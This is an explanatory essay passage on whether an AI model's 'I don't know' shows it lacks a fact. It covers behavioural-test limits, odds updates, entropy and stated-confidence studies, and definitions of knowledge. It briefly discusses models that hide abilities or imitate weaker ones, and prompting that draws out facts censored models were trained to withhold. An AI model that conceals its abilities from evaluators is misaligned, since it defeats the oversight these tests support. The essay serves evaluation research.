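Suppose one model never came across the Boardwalk in training, while another stored the fact that Oasis first played there, but its developers then trained it to answer questions about the club with "I don't know". If both models give that reply to every prompt a researcher tries, the researcher can't tell them apart from the text. The researcher needs a prompt that the two models respond to differently. The unfinished sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the" might work if the second model learned to decline only direct questions. If its training covered unfinished sentences too, the researcher has to find something else.

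Mahran (2026) proves a general version of this argument in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, showing that replies can establish that a model draws a distinction but not that it lacks one, and that no behavioural test can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker model. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) accepts the same limit and examines activations instead. It finds a signal of recognising the right option that remains when a model hides its ability but disappears when unlearning removes that ability.

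Finding a revealing prompt could take many attempts. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves differently on only a small share ε of prompts. The chance that m random prompts include at least one of these is at most mε. If one prompt in 10,000 would bring out "Oasis", 1,000 random prompts have less than a 10 percent chance of including one that does. Choosing each prompt based on earlier replies doesn't raise this limit if the revealing prompts are scattered at random, because replies to other prompts give no clue about which ones they are.

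That is a worst case, because ordinary training probably doesn't leave gaps at random, and researchers can start with likely weak points, such as the original context or a first letter. Unrelated chat in the prompt was enough to bring out some facts from the censored Chinese models.

### What a success and a failure are worth

Any test result changes the odds that the model has stored the fact:

odds after = odds before × P(result if stored) / P(result if not stored).

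Suppose that, before the test, the model is as likely to have stored the fact as not. Suppose also that a certain hint makes it answer "Oasis" 50 percent of the time if the fact is stored, and 2 percent of the time, by guessing, if it isn't. A success then moves the odds to 0.50/0.02, or 25 to 1 in favour of storage, a probability of about 96 percent. A failure moves them to 0.50/0.98, which still leaves about a 34 percent chance that the fact is stored. For a failure to be as strong evidence against storage as this success is for it, the hint would have to work on about 96 percent of stored facts.

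How much repeating the hint helps depends on whether the attempts are independent. If they are, five failures reduce the chance that the model has stored the fact to about 3 percent. If the hint instead works every time on half of the stored facts and never on the other half, five failures leave that chance at about 36 percent. A learned refusal is probably closer to the second case, since it tends to block the same answer each time. We should therefore learn more from five different prompts than from five copies of one.

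A success is strong evidence that the model has stored the answer only if the model would rarely guess it. If it would guess "Oasis" 20 percent of the time, a success puts the odds of storage at just 2.5 to 1. The starting odds also matter. If the club is so obscure that the odds of storage start at 1 to 25, the original success only raises them to even.

Researchers can estimate the guessing rate by asking the model about invented clubs. Estimating how often the hint works on stored facts is harder. They can measure this on facts the model states freely in some other context, but the hint may work better on those than on facts the model was trained to withhold.

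### A proof about a single reply

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that someone who sees only a model's text can't reliably tell an honest answer from a plausible invention. Their proof treats the model as a fixed rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply to a question. An honest model must, with probability at least 1 − ε, give the correct answer when the question has one and decline when it doesn't.

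Their example asks what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one possible world the study exists, and in another there is no such researcher. The model receives the same words in both, so its replies have the same probabilities in both. To be honest in both worlds it would need

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε) ≤ 1,

which is impossible if ε is less than one half.

Another theorem shows that training can't teach the model to answer in one world and decline in the other if the supervisor lacks the resources to check the claim about the study. The supervisor sees the same question and the same text in both worlds and therefore gives the same reward. Adding more judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous judge passed on.

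A proof-checking program has verified the central steps, but the proof's definitions don't fit a missing answer well. The proof about Dr. Yamamoto considers one model in two worlds, whereas explaining a blank reply requires comparing two models in the same world, one with the fact and one without. Their weights differ, so their replies may differ too. Even in the Yamamoto example, the study might have been in the model's training data in the world where it exists.

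The result also covers only a supervisor who sees one question and one answer, and the argument about stacked judges assumes that no judge can send "additional interactive probes". The result therefore doesn't apply to a researcher who asks about the Boardwalk in 20 different ways and compares the answers with those for an invented club. Mason and Anand mention follow-up questions among the text-only remedies, but they don't extend the proof to them.

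Mason and Anand's experiments show that text can carry some of the missing information. They asked four small open models how confident they were in their answers, and the models tended to report more confidence in inventions than in correct answers. The AUROC was 0.28 to 0.36, well below chance. Because the reversal is consistent, the reports can still help tell the two apart, although Mason and Anand see the result as a failure of stated confidence. Treating high confidence as a warning would change the AUROC to 0.64 to 0.72, but a user would have to know in advance that the reports are reversed.

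The extra signal they propose is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

Entropy is low when one token dominates. The four models received 200 questions, half with a checkable answer and half with none, such as questions about invented diseases. Entropy separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.757. It was then used to choose which replies to check, and any invention caught was replaced with a statement that the system couldn't answer. Without checks, 75.8 percent of the replies were acceptable. The table gives the percentage after checking. The column for random choice is calculated by assuming that checking a tenth of the replies catches a tenth of the errors.

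| Share checked | Random choice | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Entropy, with a lookup for citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2 | 79.2 | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| 20% | 80.6 | 82.8 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| 30% | 83.1 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 91.8 |

Entropy does better than reply length at every level, by 2.5 to 3.9 points. At the highest level, though, checking replies at random would have produced about half of entropy's gain over no checking.

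Entropy is less useful for explaining a refusal. Mason and Anand acknowledge that a model trained to decline produces "I don't know" with low entropy, as it does a confident correct answer, so the entropy would probably be low whether or not the model had stored "Oasis". Invented citations also tend to have lower entropy than real ones, but the method needs them to have higher entropy. The paper is inconsistent about the direction in other cases too. One graph shows plausible inventions with higher entropy than known facts, while the caption of another describes inventions as having lower entropy.

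### Is "I don't know" evidence?

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether models with up to 52 billion parameters could report their own knowledge. They had a model propose an answer, then measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true. They also trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly.

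The larger models were well calibrated when the questions were in a suitable format, meaning that answers they rated 70 percent likely were right about 70 percent of the time. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made them less accurate and less well calibrated. Predictions made from the question alone generalized only partly to new kinds of task.

Kadavath and colleagues define "I know" as the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct, so even a perfect prediction of that share would only indicate what the model can produce. A model that had stored the Boardwalk fact but couldn't recall it would be right to predict a low share.

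Those numbers came from the model's probabilities or from a trained output, but users normally see confidence expressed in words. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes later tests in which such statements were overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found all its main chat models overconfident on a hard ten-option exam, but the problem varied with the task.

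A model's stated confidence may track something other than correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

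Even if the ratings tracked only correctness, they would predict a model's choice to answer or decline better than they predict correctness. If a model declines whenever its rating is below 60, the rating predicts the choice perfectly, even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore took the ratings of four models that answered without reasoning and removed whatever the ratings shared with the token probabilities, which predicted correctness better. What remained still predicted the choice (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer, before the model was offered the choice, predicted the choice with an AUROC of about 0.94 and correctness with only 0.66.

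An "I don't know" is therefore better evidence of how readily a model commits to an answer than of what it has stored. It is still some evidence that the model's answer was wrong, because in every test the models declined more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. If a model declines after 40 percent of its wrong answers and 20 percent of its right ones, an "I don't know" doubles the odds that its answer was wrong. If half of that model's answers are right overall, one in three of those it withholds would have been correct.

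*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. On 100 trivia questions, the confidence stated by two models separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. But one model made only nine errors and the other eight, so one more confident mistake could have lowered the separation score noticeably. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning also moved 4 to 9 percent of the answers across a confidence cut-off of 0.8.

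| Source | Questions | AUROC of stated confidence for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Mason and Anand | Real facts mixed with plausible inventions | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Kumaran | Four sets of difficult questions | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Meyer and colleagues | 100 trivia questions, mostly answered correctly | 0.94 and 0.96 |

Both the models and the questions differ, so the table can't show what causes the spread. But a question about something that doesn't exist is an especially hard test, because the model has to reject the question. The trivia result is probably too optimistic for an obscure club like the Boardwalk.

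Training also sets how sure a model must be before it answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) varied the penalty for wrong answers during training. In one logic example, a model trained without a penalty was wrong 62.5 percent of the time, while one trained with a penalty was wrong 4.7 percent of the time and sometimes said it didn't know. Models gave similar explanations for declining whether they had avoided an error or passed up a question that models with a lower penalty often got right.

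The answer options in a question can produce an "I don't know". Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic problems whose correct answer was always true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5 percent of the time, and accuracy fell by about 20 points. Adding an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead had almost the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

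The researchers then took the problems on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and removed that option. The models got about 66 percent right. Guessing would give 50 percent, so if they solved some problems and guessed the rest, they solved about a third (0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66), not most of them as the paper claims. When asked why they had abstained, the models attributed this to the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6 percent of cases. But "Unknown" in these puzzles normally means that the premises don't determine the answer, so that explanation follows naturally from the option they had picked.

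The effect was much smaller on four-option exam questions, including factual ones, where the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4 percent of the time, so it may matter little for a question like the Boardwalk one. Models' accounts of their own failures are no more reliable in other settings. Their tip-of-the-tongue reports were only weakly related to what they could recognise, and Qwen answered that no concept had been injected when its middle layers had registered one.

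### Does doubt appear without training?

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns to admit ignorance just from learning to predict text. They trained a 318-million-parameter model only on Classical Chinese, with no chat training. They compared its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, on 92 real historical events and 92 invented ones. Perplexity was on average 2.39 times as high for the invented events. Some of the difference may come from the strangeness of the invented events, one of which has an explorer presenting the emperor with the art of flight.

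Over seven stages of training, the perplexity ratio between invented and real events rose from 1.21 to 1.50. Throughout, the model expressed uncertainty in only about 2 to 8 percent of its replies to unfamiliar questions, with no upward trend. The evidence for the rise in the ratio is weak because it comes from only three prompts of each kind, but the difference at the end of training is much better established.

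The model expressed doubt more often about familiar subjects (8.3 percent) than unfamiliar ones (3.5 percent). Chen and colleagues attribute this to a convention in the old texts, where an official says "This foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed answer. They also tested English and Japanese models that had no chat training. None of the eight models expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions, although six assigned lower probability to invented history than to real history.

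The researchers conclude that admitting ignorance requires explicit training. Their largest model had only 1.56 billion parameters, and they counted set phrases, a method that would miss subtler expressions of doubt. Still, the results show that "I don't know" can be a stylistic habit. In a chat model, the phrase reflects what the developers rewarded, so the phrase's value as evidence has to be measured separately for each model.

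### What does it mean to say that a model knows something?

Even a researcher with unlimited tests might be unable to say whether a model knows which band made its debut at the Boardwalk. The model might pick "Oasis" from four options but never name the band without them. A probe might rank "Oasis" first even though the model can't use the fact to answer related questions, such as whether the band that made its debut there included two brothers.

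A model that passes a harder test of these abilities may still fail an easier one. In the Volvo example, a probe ranked an answer first, though the model never produced it. When given a first letter, models also produced many words that they had failed to recognise among four options.

Philosophers disagree about knowledge in people too. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions to language models and illustrated them with Llama 3 8B. The model generated the true statement that platypuses are mammals, but it also generated the statements that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals.

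| To know a fact, a model must | Does Llama 3 know that platypuses are mammals? |
|---|---|
| Be confident of it, accept everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that contradicts it | No |
| Be confident of it and have a justification | Yes, because it gave a sound explanation |
| Hold it in a store of known facts | The definition is too vague to be useful |
| Believe it only because it aims at the truth | Nobody has an established test for this |
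| Be confident of it and make mostly correct predictions from it | Yes, because most mammals don't lay eggs |

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The definition based on aiming at the truth was among the most popular in both groups, although it is one of the hardest to test. When asked whether language models know things today, 54 percent of the philosophers said no and 11 percent said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31 percent said no and 34 percent said yes.

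A single verdict can be useful in practice. A developer who has tried to remove dangerous material must decide whether to release the model, and conflicting test results alone don't settle the question. A fixed standard also stops researchers from choosing whichever test supports their conclusion. If storage is one fact about the weights, the tests may differ only in how sensitively they detect it. One success on an answer that is hard to guess can then outweigh several failures, as the odds calculation shows.

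But a model may not have a single store of knowledge to detect. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* argues that models keep separate copies of a fact for different tasks. If so, whether a model knows a fact on one task may not tell us whether it knows it on another. The result also depends on the threshold, because a model "knows" many more facts if one correct answer is enough than if it must answer every question correctly. A single verdict also doesn't show what needs fixing, since a model that recognises "Oasis" but can't produce the name needs better recall rather than more facts.

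A single verdict on whether a model knows something is reasonable once it is clear which ability matters for the purpose at hand. For dangerous material, the model should count as knowing anything that can practically be extracted from it. For a quiz assistant, an answer that only a probe can find is useless. For explaining why a model gave no answer, "picks Oasis from four options but never named it in 20 attempts" is more useful than "knows" or "doesn't know".
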